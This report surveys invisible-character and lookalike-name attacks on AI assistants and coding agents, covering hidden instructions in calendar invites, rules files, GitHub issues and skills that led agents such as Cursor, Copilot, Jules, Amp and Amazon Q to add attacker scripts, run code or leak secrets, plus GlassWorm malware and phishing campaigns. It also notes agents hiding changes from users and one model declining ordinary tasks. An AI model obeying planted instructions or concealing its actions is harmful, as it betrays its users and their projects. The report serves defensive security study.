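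Gemini's result had practical consequences because the assistant could read a user's calendar. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a meeting invitation whose title and details looked normal on screen but contained invisible characters. Gemini read these too and gave the user a false organizer and meeting link, even if the user hadn't accepted the invitation.

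Much of the hidden text in that invitation was false information rather than commands. Training a model to refuse hidden commands would therefore not solve the whole problem, because a model can still mislead its user by repeating false information it has read.

Google declined to fix the behaviour. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that the company called it social engineering (an attack that works by deceiving a person) and held users responsible for avoiding it. Users can't reasonably protect themselves from text they can't see, especially when it reaches them through an assistant they trust, though Google is right that someone still has to believe the false details or follow the link.

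Claude's response to instructions written in tag characters has differed between products. The chatbot resisted them in FireTail's 2025 test, but Claude Opus 4 followed them every time in Graves's trials that used harmless instructions and gave the model a code tool and hints. Graves reached the model through Anthropic's API, which lets developers connect their own software to it. The chatbot may have filtered out the characters, or it may have resisted because it received no hint. FireTail's result doesn't show which explanation is right.

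Embrace The Red reported a similar difference in February 2026. In an earlier test, Rehberger hid instructions in a skill, a text file that teaches an agent how to do a task, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed them. *Scary Agent Skills* reports that when Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused. Anthropic's chat website, claude.ai, did not have the same protection for skills at about that time. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot when it used a Claude 4.5 model.

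The result for Claude Code changed within about a week, so a test result for "Claude" means little without the product and the date. Rehberger didn't know whether the change was a deliberate defence by Anthropic or an accident.

Claude Code's refusals show that some part of the system received the characters and recognized them. If a product gives a normal answer instead, it may have removed the characters, failed to decode them, or decoded them and ignored the instruction. To find out which protection is working, a developer has to test the filter and the model separately.

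Cloud companies advise developers not to rely on the model alone. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* treats tag characters as a risk for the whole application. Microsoft recommends removing or normalizing invisible characters before an AI assistant reads an email. In 2026, it found that senders of fraudulent email were using tag characters to evade filters. A filter on the user's messages wouldn't cover text that a coding agent may receive by other routes, such as files, web pages and command output.

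### What newer models add

The newest models in these tests of invisible characters, GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, are no longer current. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) tested newer models with 43 real attacks from GitHub, and four of the five models, including all three from the Claude 5.5 family, never followed the hidden instructions. However, those attacks used HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but models receive as ordinary text. The results suggest that newer models are better at refusing planted instructions, but they don't establish whether the models can decode invisible characters or would also refuse the instructions they decoded.

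## What has been shown against coding agents?

Security researchers have publicly shown several coding agents following invisible instructions to change code, run commands or send out a secret. The demonstrations used real products with real tools, so they are closer to an attack than the trivia questions in the Reverse CAPTCHA study. But the researchers chose the set-up and did not report success rates, so their results prove that an attack was possible but don't show that it would usually work.

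### Rules files in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

A rules file contains instructions for a coding agent working on a project, such as which coding standards to follow. Developers often copy these files from public collections, and teams usually keep them in the shared project.

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security published an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file that looked harmless but contained further instructions in invisible characters. The visible text told the agent to follow good practice for HTML, the language of web pages, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. When the researchers asked the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to create a simple web page, it added a script from a website the attacker controlled and did not mention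 the script in its reply. GitHub Copilot did the same.

The hidden text requested the script, described it as a security requirement and part of company policy, and told the agent not to mention the change. The agents may have obeyed because the request sounded legitimate and came from a file they were supposed to follow; the invisible characters only hid the request from people.

An attacker could share such a file on a forum, include it in a project template or propose it to an open-source project. Pillar found that GitHub's pages for reviewing proposed changes didn't show the hidden characters either. Once a project had accepted the file, it could affect everyone who used an agent on that project, and copies of the project would often include it too.

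The attack still required a developer to adopt the file and accept the agent's work. The script appeared as ordinary text in the finished page, so a developer who read the code could have found it. Karliner suggests that hidden rules could also make an agent choose weak encryption or write a faulty login check. Those changes would be much harder to notice, but the published demonstration used only the script.

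Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it did not change its position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. Pillar reported the attack to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub's answer is reasonable for the script, which a developer could see. But it doesn't address the rules file, which a developer could read carefully without finding anything wrong. GitHub reduced that problem on 1 May, when its website began to warn about hidden text in files.

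### Bug reports and source files

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report on an AI tool every day. According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025), the series had covered ten products by mid-month, and all had prompt injection problems. Several of that month's reports, including those on Google's Jules, Sourcegraph's Amp and Amazon Q Developer, described attacks that used invisible tag characters.

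Jules can take a GitHub issue and carry out the work it describes. On most public projects, any GitHub user can open an issue. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an issue whose visible text asked for one small comment in a program. Invisible text after that request told Jules to also add a function, then compile and test the program. When Rehberger asked Jules to look at the issue, Jules wrote a plan, the product approved it automatically, and Jules added the function and ran the code.

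The test shows that a stranger's bug report could lead Jules to write and run code its user had not requested. That code was a function that only printed a message, so the test doesn't establish that Jules would have added something obviously harmful.

On 15 August, Rehberger tried a new feature that let users assign an issue to Jules by labelling it. Jules copied the text of the issue, including the hidden characters. The Jules website didn't display those characters, but Jules's plan listed the extra function and the step that would run the code. A user who compared the plan with the visible issue could have noticed the difference.

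Rehberger had told Google in February 2024 that its Gemini models could follow hidden text, and Google had accepted this as a valid bug. The models were less capable then, but Gemini 2.5 often followed such text. Rehberger reported the attack on Jules on 26 May 2025. By the time the post appeared, Jules had moved from trial to general release, and as far as Rehberger could tell, Google had not fixed the problem.

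In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, hidden text made the coding agent Amp search for an environment variable, a setting in which developers often store passwords and keys. Amp then put the variable's value into a web address and opened it, which would send the value to whoever ran the website. The hidden text could be part of any harmless-looking text that Amp processed.

A short visible phrase before the hidden text made this attack considerably more reliable. Rehberger also had to get around the models' frequent refusals to put a secret key in a web address.

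Rehberger reported the problem to Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025, and the company quickly fixed it. Amp apparently now removes or neutralizes the characters before processing the text, which Embrace The Red calls "a simple and effective fix".

Amazon Q Developer, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, had more than a million downloads. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* shows that the extension followed invisible instructions in a file. An attacker could combine this with another flaw that Rehberger had found to run any command on the developer's computer. The attack was less reliable than one in ordinary text, because the Claude models behind the product sometimes refused to follow invisible instructions. As with Amp, a visible phrase before the invisible text helped the attack succeed.

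Rehberger reported this attack on 5 July, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said it had resolved the problem by 8 August. AWS decided not to publish an advisory or a CVE number, so developers who still had the old version received no official warning.

These products inherited the weakness from the models they used. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI was the only model company that had dealt with tag characters before they reached its models, and Anthropic did not intend to do so. In Graves's tests, GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters. Graves tentatively attributed this to the tokenizer, but a filter at OpenAI would also help explain it. If a model company leaves the characters in, every developer who builds a product on its model has to remember to remove them. Sourcegraph and AWS did so only after Rehberger's reports.

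### Skills

For the Claude Code test in February 2026, Rehberger copied a skill on security practices from OpenAI's published collection and added an invisible line. Someone reading the altered version would have seen no difference from the original. Agents load most of a skill's text only when they need the skill. When a user ran the altered skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a set phrase, then downloaded a script from the internet and ran it.

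Rehberger had switched on automatic approval of commands for the video. Without that setting, the user would normally have had a chance to see the command and stop it, so the hidden text itself defeated only one of the two human checks. Claude Code was refusing by 10 February.

Rehberger also scanned two collections of skills, one from OpenAI and one for OpenClaw, another AI agent. The scanner flags long unbroken runs of tag characters, which could spell out a message, and also reports other invisible characters. It found nothing clearly malicious. Most of the invisible characters it found belonged to emoji, and a few were in test cases for security scanners.

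According to Embrace The Red, people had recently found a good deal of malware in skills, including some in OpenClaw's collection. The scan therefore suggests that publishers of malicious skills usually don't use invisible text. However, it covered only the skills available at the time, so it may have missed some that the collections had already removed.

Attackers tried hidden text in rules files a few months later. The Hacker News (2026) describes TrapDoor, a campaign in May that used 34 malicious packages to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware left rules files for Cursor and Claude Code on infected computers as one of several ways to keep its access. The attackers also proposed such files to well-known AI projects, including LangChain. Hidden instructions in the files told agents to run a "security scan" that would actually find secrets and send them out. Phoenix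 Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports that the hidden instructions used zero-width characters.

The security company Socket believes the attackers were testing whether projects would accept the files and whether agents would act on them. The Hacker News reports no case in which an agent acted on them. TrapDoor is therefore evidence that criminals consider the method worth trying, but not that it has worked for them.

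### What does hiding the text add?

In most of these cases, a person could have stopped the attack if the instructions had not been written in hidden characters. A maintainer might have rejected the rules file, a developer might have refused to install the skill, and a user might not have given the issue to Jules.

Invisible characters don't make a model more likely to follow an instruction, and they made the attack on Amazon Q less reliable. Two of the attacks worked better with visible phrases, which an attentive reader could notice. Ordinary files rarely contain long runs of invisible characters, so a scanner or a model can treat them as suspicious without interpreting the message, whereas a malicious sentence in plain English may look like any other instruction.

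Hiding the text therefore helps an attacker mainly when someone would otherwise read it and recognize the danger. Developers often give an agent a project they haven't read closely, so a visible attack may be enough.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested visible attacks in 20 real open-source projects. They planted a command that would send a secret to a server they controlled. In half of the tests, the command was in a file the agent would use for its task. In the other half, it was in a separate script that this file called, stored in a deeper folder. The researchers let the agents act without approval and counted an attack as successful when the server received the secret.

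The agents had to install a project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was most vulnerable when it ran tests. With GPT-5.4, 45.5% of attacks succeeded in that task, compared with 24.9% for installation, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. These rates cover all the request wordings, skills and rules supplied.

The researchers also compared agents. The table shows the results for running tests after an ordinary request, with no added skills or rules. OpenCode is an open-source agent that can use models from different companies.

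| Agent and model | Successful attacks (%) | Runs in which the agent gave a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 10.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

Each percentage comes from at most 40 runs, so small differences mean little. The large gap between Codex and the other two agents also appeared in the averages over four wordings of the request, with about 160 runs per combination. Codex's rates were 44.7% and 41.9% with its two models, compared with 12.2% for Claude Code and 13.1% for OpenCode.

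Codex and OpenCode had very different results with the same model, so the software around a model matters a good deal. An agent may have a low attack success rate because it stopped before running the poisoned file, rather than because it was careful.

The study's records make this hard to rule out. In one set of figures, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 37% of its tasks without added skills or rules, OpenCode completed 21% and Claude Code completed none of 610. These figures are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives a completion rate of 64% for the same Codex runs. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, Claude Code's 12.5% is evidence that attacks succeeded less often, but weaker evidence that the agent recognized them. It warned the user in only 7.5% of those runs.

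Very short, vague requests raised a similar problem. They reduced the average success rate of attacks on Codex across all tasks from 25.8% to 20.5%, but in one case that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent did less work and never reached the poisoned tests.

Codex often ran the malicious command even after reading it. When the task was to run tests and Codex had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in about half of the runs, and Codex gave a warning in 11% of them. When the task was to install the project and Codex had read the file, the attack succeeded in about a quarter of the runs, and Codex gave a warning in 36%.

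Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's reason for opening the file. When the agent installed axios, a JavaScript package, it examined the setup file, found a suspicious command and warned the user. When it had to run the tests for the same project, it treated a poisoned test file as part of the test environment and kept trying to make the tests work. Both the agent and a human reviewer could have seen the command in either file.

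Explicit security rules did little to stop the attacks. Codex gave warnings in 14.8% of runs when it had ordinary skills and security rules, compared with 10.5% when it had neither, but the attack success rate barely changed (22.3% against 22.6%). The warning often came too late to stop the command.

The study doesn't directly test what hidden text adds, because its attacks used working code. Such code does its damage as soon as the agent runs it, even if the model wouldn't follow an attacker's instructions, whereas invisible instructions work only if the model follows them. An attacker who can get working code into a test file may therefore have little need to make the model follow instructions.

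Rules files offer a closer comparison. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews an earlier study that used 314 different malicious instructions to attack coding editors. Success rates ranged from 41% (attempts to gain lasting access) to 84% (attempts to steal data). The review's example is a readable instruction in a rules file. The rates date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better, but the results show that a readable instruction could be enough.

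None of these studies compared visible and invisible versions of the same instruction on the same agent. Such a test would show how much reliability an attacker loses by hiding the text. It would also need human reviewers, because the benefit of hiding the text depends on how often people would have caught the visible version.

Attackers can also avoid attention in other ways, such as with the HTML comments in the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a project that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put the user's credentials at risk. Removing invisible characters might not stop such attacks.

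### Have lookalike names misled an agent?

There appears to be no public case in which a lookalike letter in a package name, web address or tool name misled a coding agent. Maloyan and Namiot list malicious tools with similar names as a possible attack, but a similar name doesn't have to contain a lookalike character.

The closest experiment is about how agents choose tools. An agent may have access to hundreds of tools, some published by strangers, and it chooses between them by reading their names and descriptions. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) added five decoys at a time to a collection of 300 tools. A search program picked the ten tools that best matched a request, and a language model chose one of them. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds and designed each new set of decoys in response to the model's last choice.

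Some letters in the decoy tools' names were lookalikes, so a check for exact duplicates would miss them. The decoys also copied the input format of real tools and carried labels such as "official" or "v2".

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Without decoys, the models chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time. With the most persuasive decoys, the chance of choosing correctly in all ten rounds was at most about 20%, with 95% confidence. This measure is strict because one wrong choice counted as failure. The corresponding limit for Llama 3.1 8B after a single round was 50%.

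The lookalike letters probably contributed little to that result. Removing the lookalikes, the copied formats and the labels together raised the limit for Llama only from 20% to 33%. A defence that converted lookalikes to ordinary letters and removed near-duplicates raised it to just 22%. The models seem to have responded mainly to what the decoys claimed to do.

The same defence helped more in a different test, which used many similar tools to try to push the right one out of the search results. There the limit rose from 20% to 45%. But the defence both converted letters and removed near-duplicates, so the improvement may have come from the removal alone. The experiment also used small models that chose tools for general requests, so it provides little evidence about current coding agents.

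Agents do make dangerous mistakes with names that contain only ordinary letters. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) distinguishes three ways to exploit package names. An attacker can register a common misspelling, publish a package under a name that a company uses internally, or register a name that language models tend to invent.

Aikido, a security company, describes an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, which its researcher Charlie Eriksen registered in January 2026. No package with that name had ever existed. The name seems to combine those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared in a set of 47 skills written by a language model, and real agents were trying to run the package. Nobody had planted the name, but an attacker could have registered it before Eriksen did.

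Agents can also get project addresses wrong. A developer may ask an agent to download a project without giving the owner's name, which GitHub needs to find the right copy. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models invented the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular projects. Some of the invented addresses were available for anyone to register. In tests, commercial coding assistants made this mistake and downloaded a project containing the researchers' malicious instructions.

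An agent that supplies a package name from memory will probably write it in ordinary letters. An attacker exploiting this therefore gains little from a Cyrillic letter and does better to register the name the agent is likely to write. The TrapDoor packages also had plausible names in ordinary letters, such as `wallet-security-checker`.

A lookalike name could matter more when an agent copies it from an installation guide or a bug report. The agent might then download the attacker's package while the person approving the command sees a familiar name. But Nesbitt (2026) points out that agents often install packages without human review, and describes a compromised release that coding agents installed automatically. The release gave attackers access to keys and other credentials, even though its name was not disguised.

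## How often do such attacks occur in practice?

The largest count of hidden instructions on GitHub found about one attack on an AI agent in every 3.3 million items, but it did not cover invisible characters in the places where most attacks occur. Criminals have used invisible characters on a large scale for two other purposes, hiding malware from developers and getting fraudulent email past filters.

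### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. Of these, 95.1 million were all the public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. The other 47.6 million, which included comments and code reviews, came from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and went back to August 2025. The archive is now far from complete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers had collected themselves.

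They first searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many of these were ordinary English or came from people discussing prompt injection. The researchers therefore looked for hidden text, whatever its wording. Their program extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments.

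| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, not counting routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Items a fast language model flagged | 34,448 |
| Items a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items left after a check against project templates | 5,251 |
| Items confirmed by hand as aimed at AI | 2,281 |

The template check was necessary because GitHub copies a project's standard form, including any hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request. The contributor then appears to have hidden the project's notes. Notes copied this way made up 60% of the items the stronger model had kept.

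The researchers then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items by hand and discarded false positives, tests that owners had run on their own projects, harmless probes openly identified as security tests, and markers that no AI would read. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of those were real. It had put another 11 real attacks in a milder category. Without the review, the number of attacks would have been more than twenty times too high. The review could not recover attacks that the models had missed earlier, so the true number may be higher.

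### What the hidden text was for

The 2,281 texts came from 435 projects and amounted to about 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with an earlier study of the open web, which found roughly 13 per million pages.

Most of the texts were harmless. Two-thirds (1,519) were notes that projects had left for their own agents, such as one marking a task as claimed so that other agents would skip it. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, for example with a request that GitHub Copilot review code in Japanese. A further 345 were intended to restrict agents or expose them, often with an instruction not to edit the part of a form meant for a person.

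The remaining 43 were attacks, which Nakibly and Babo defined as attempts to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. Eleven were bait issues that one account filed in its own projects on a single day. The issues contained instructions for any agent working on them to first give all the account's projects a star, GitHub's mark of approval. Counting these issues as one event would reduce the total to 33 attacks.

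The attackers chose their targets carefully. They put 39 of the 43 attacks in issues and aimed 24 at a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nineteen were in projects owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied how the project used it.

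Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The report contained a hidden comment instructing the duplicate-checking agent to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Sixteen attacks were attempts to use the agent for some other job, and eight were attempts to forge its decision, for instance with a false note that someone had already reviewed the issue.

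Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and half of the accounts that still existed had been open for at least 2.8 years before the attack. Nakibly and Babo counted these cases because such a service can receive a real secret.

An average of one in 3.3 million understates the risk to a prominent project. Gemini CLI alone received four attacks. Attack text also tends to stay online, because closing an issue doesn't delete it. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one targeted project had itself removed an attack.

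Hidden text aimed at AI is becoming more common, but the number of attacks does not appear to be rising. Between June and September, the rate of hidden text rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because more projects left notes for their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, including the eleven bait issues, followed by 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

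Attackers could imitate the harmless notes, however. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same words, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote them may accept a forgery as real. The researchers found no attack that had copied a project's real notes.

### Would the attacks have worked?

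Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks to five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The models could ask to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools only recorded these requests. Every model received each item once in full and once without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the model followed the hidden instructions and did not take the same action when they were removed.

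| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

*Results for the 43 items with their hidden text.*

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. It followed half of those that tried to forge a decision, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures happened when it was sorting issues. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

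No attack worked on any model after the researchers removed the HTML comments.

Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every attack, but in about half the cases it gave no answer, so it didn't do its ordinary job either. It also gave no answer to six of the items without hidden text, which suggests that the visible text sometimes caused the refusal.

The 19% is not a forecast for real projects. Each model gave only one response per item, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step alone. They also wrote short, typical instructions for the agents instead of using the targeted projects' own, which might have made the attacks easier or harder.

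### What the census says about invisible characters

Nakibly and Babo conclude that invisible Unicode "plays a negligible role in the wild". Their evidence supports this only for README files, the descriptions that appear on projects' front pages. In issues, pull requests and comments, their program extracted only HTML comments, so it would have missed an instruction written in invisible tag characters.

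The README search was broader. It covered the two million projects with the most stars and looked for tag characters, zero-width characters, bidirectional overrides and clusters of variation selectors, as well as HTML comments and two other ways of hiding text. It found invisible characters in 1,777 files, or 0.09%. The researchers decoded all 1,797 passages by hand because a classifier can't assess text that is still encoded.

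Almost all of the characters were legitimate. They were part of emoji, flags, Persian and Arabic spelling, or alternative letter shapes, or were left over from copying and pasting. Some projects that test AI systems contained demonstrations of hidden writing or jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. Several automatically generated lists also contained copies of one well-known jailbreak.

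Only one passage was an instruction for an agent reading the README. The instruction, written in tag characters, was for language models, "especially copilot", to praise every contribution by a particular person, address the project's author by an honorific and keep the instructions confidential. Nakibly and Babo did not count it as an attack.

They also checked 250,000 READMEs from projects created during one week in October 2026, in case attackers preferred obscure new projects. They found no attacks there, and none of the 587 passages with invisible characters was a prompt injection.

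But READMEs are weak evidence of what attackers prefer, because a project's maintainers write them and few maintainers want to attack their own visitors. The two million files contained only four attacks of any kind, or two if copies of the same project are counted once. Nearly all the attacks were in issues, most of which are written by strangers, but nobody checked the issues for invisible characters.

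Nakibly and Babo argue that they probably missed little, since 105 of the 107 projects with AI-directed text in their READMEs had used HTML comments. HTML comments are easy to write and don't look suspicious, because many projects use them. It is reasonable to guess that attackers would use them too, but attackers have more reason to avoid filters, and a filter that removes HTML comments would leave tag characters in place. One attacker filed the same request twice, the second time with its characters obfuscated to get past a filter, though the paper does not specify how.

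The census did not cover source code, commit messages or the instruction files that projects write for agents, and it did not look for confusable letters. Johann Rehberger scanned two skill collections, a small part of what the census left out, and found nothing clearly malicious. How often attackers put invisible instructions in issues is therefore unknown.

### GlassWorm

In October 2025, Koi Security discovered malicious extensions on Open VSX, a public registry of add-ons for Visual Studio Code and similar editors. It named the malware GlassWorm. SecurityWeek reported that the malware included variation selectors, which looked like blank lines or spaces to a developer reviewing the code.

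Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* describes how the extensions worked. One file contained 6,492 invisible characters, which another part of the extension converted into a JavaScript program and ran. That program downloaded more malware, which searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallets and the credentials developers use to publish code. The downloaded malware could also give the attackers remote control of the computer.

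The invisible text was a program, so the attack didn't depend on a model reading or obeying anything.

The first reports exaggerated some details. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), by the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, states that GlassWorm stole credentials that the attackers could use to infect more extensions, but did not spread by itself as a true worm does. The foundation also thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims, because bots had inflated the figure. It considered the incident closed on 21 October.

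*Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) gives the security company Aikido's timeline of how the campaign continued on other platforms. Aikido first found the same technique in March 2025, in packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. On 31 October 2025, it discovered that the attackers had moved to GitHub. In March 2026, it found at least 151 affected GitHub repositories (stored projects), most likely compromised between 3 and 9 March. One belonged to the organisation behind the coding agent OpenCode. Two npm packages and a Visual Studio Code extension followed on 12 March.

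Aikido found the repositories by searching for the visible code that converts the invisible characters. The true number was probably higher, because people had already deleted many affected repositories. Unlike the census, this search had no known total, so it gives a minimum number of victims rather than a rate.

The malicious code arrived alongside ordinary-looking changes, such as small bug fixes and new version numbers. Makari suggests that the attackers used AI to write these changes or reused earlier ones. Reuse seems at least as likely, since a change that is mostly real looks natural. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to overwrite the main version of more than 300 GitHub repositories. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* reports that, in a related set of Python projects, they added their code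 to the latest genuine change and kept its original description and author.

OpenSourceMalware connected the Python projects to GlassWorm because the malware in both got its instructions from the same address on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. It reported more than 433 compromised repositories, packages and extensions in the March campaign. More than 200 of these were Python repositories, where the attackers scrambled their code with visible characters.

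Invisible characters were therefore not essential to the campaign, because an attacker who can overwrite a project with stolen credentials doesn't have to get the change past a reviewer. Hiding the code could still delay its discovery by anyone who looked at the file later.

The GlassWorm attackers planted another 73 extensions on Open VSX and activated six of them, according to SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX*. Then, on 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, cut off all four channels through which the attackers controlled infected computers. About two weeks later, the security company Socket found new malware in Visual Studio Code extensions. Socket linked it to GlassWorm's developer with medium confidence, according to Security Point Break (2026).

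### "Private use" characters and MITRE's entry

Several accounts of GlassWorm misidentify its characters. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* calls them Private Use Area characters, but the ranges it gives, U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF, are the two blocks of variation selectors. Unicode leaves the meaning of private-use characters to whoever uses them. A scanner that looked only for private-use characters would miss the ones in GlassWorm.

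MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use, added "Invisible Unicode" on 22 April 2026 as technique T1027.018, under *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026). The entry's only example is GlassWorm. It also mentions variation selectors, zero-width spaces and bidirectional controls, and notes that some attackers hide prompt injections for AI systems in emails and documents.

An ATT&CK entry gives security teams a shared name for a technique, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use it. MITRE ATT&CK states that preventive controls can't easily stop this technique because it abuses normal system features. It recommends watching for scripts that look nearly empty, decode something when they run, and then start other programs or connect to the internet. That advice suits GlassWorm, but it wouldn't detect a hidden instruction that a model simply reads.

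### Invisible characters in fraudulent email

The largest known use of these characters, by number of messages, was in phishing emails rather than code. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe how their team at Microsoft discovered it while searching email for tag characters, hoping to catch instructions hidden from people but meant for AI assistants.

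At first, the search matched harmless messages containing the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji include tag characters. After the team excluded these messages, most remaining matches came from email security systems and researchers testing the technique.

On 9 February 2026, the search flagged more than 1.3 million messages. It had flagged about 21,000 the day before, although a caption in the same report puts the normal level in the low thousands. The messages offered business loans and credit, and most came from a group of about 150 web domains whose names matched those offers. Sending almost stopped at weekends. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February and fell sharply after 15 May.

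The messages the team examined contained no instructions for an AI. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for that exact word would miss it. A filter based on a language model might also have trouble with the changed tokens.

Kochavi and Wolstencroft don't show that the trick worked. Other checks, such as sender and link reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters, but 1% of the busiest day's messages would still be more than 20,000. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service used to send most of the messages, told Microsoft that its own checks produced the same result with or without the invisible characters.

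The fraud began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them. The report doesn't establish why they stopped, but they evidently didn't need the technique. Microsoft points out that tag characters are so rare in normal email that they can make a message easier to detect. Microsoft sells email protection, but its claim is consistent with the trouble it had finding many legitimate uses for the characters besides the three flags.

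### Who was deceived?

| Case | What the attackers did | Who or what missed it | Who or what received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in GitHub issues | Put instructions in HTML comments | People reading the web page | A model |
| GlassWorm | Wrote a program in variation selectors | Developers looking at the code | Software that ran the program |
| Fraudulent email | Split words with tag characters | Filters, if the trick worked | A person reading the email |

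Developers could not see part of GlassWorm's code because their display left it out, but JavaScript executed everything in the files. In the email campaign, recipients saw the words the attacker intended, while the filter received different text. The attacker deceived the recipients with an ordinary false offer.

The GitHub attacks worked only if the model processed the hidden text and treated a stranger's instruction as legitimate. None of the cases described here is a confirmed example of criminals successfully attacking a coding agent this way with invisible characters. The people behind TrapDoor tried it with rules files, but no agent is known to have followed the instructions in them.

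In the email campaign, a model used as a filter would fail by missing a word it would normally recognize, without having to decode a message or follow an instruction. Boucher and colleagues exploited the same weakness in 2021.

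## Can normalization and script-mixing checks find confusable characters?

Software can find many confusable characters by comparing names using a published table of lookalikes, and some by checking whether a name mixes alphabets. Normalization, the usual way of standardizing Unicode text, finds far fewer. All three methods miss some imitations, and most of the false alarms affect people who write code in languages other than English.

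### What normalization changes

Unicode often allows more than one way to store the same text. The letter "é" may be a single code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and a program that compares bytes would treat the two as different. Normalization converts both to one standard form.

Di Cristofaro explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of "é". Compatibility equivalents share a basic meaning but may look different, like a superscript "n" and an ordinary one. NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds.

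| Text in the file | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" and a combining accent | é (one code point) | é (one code point) |
| Superscript ⁿ | ⁿ | n |
| Full-width Ａ | Ａ | A |
| Circled ① | ① | 1 |
| Mathematical 𝒓 | 𝒓 | r |
| Cyrillic о | Cyrillic о | Cyrillic о |

The Latin and Cyrillic "o" look the same but belong to different alphabets, so they are not equivalent in either sense. Both forms therefore leave `scоpe`, spelled with a Cyrillic "о", unchanged. If NFKC replaced the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one, it would put Latin letters into ordinary Russian words.

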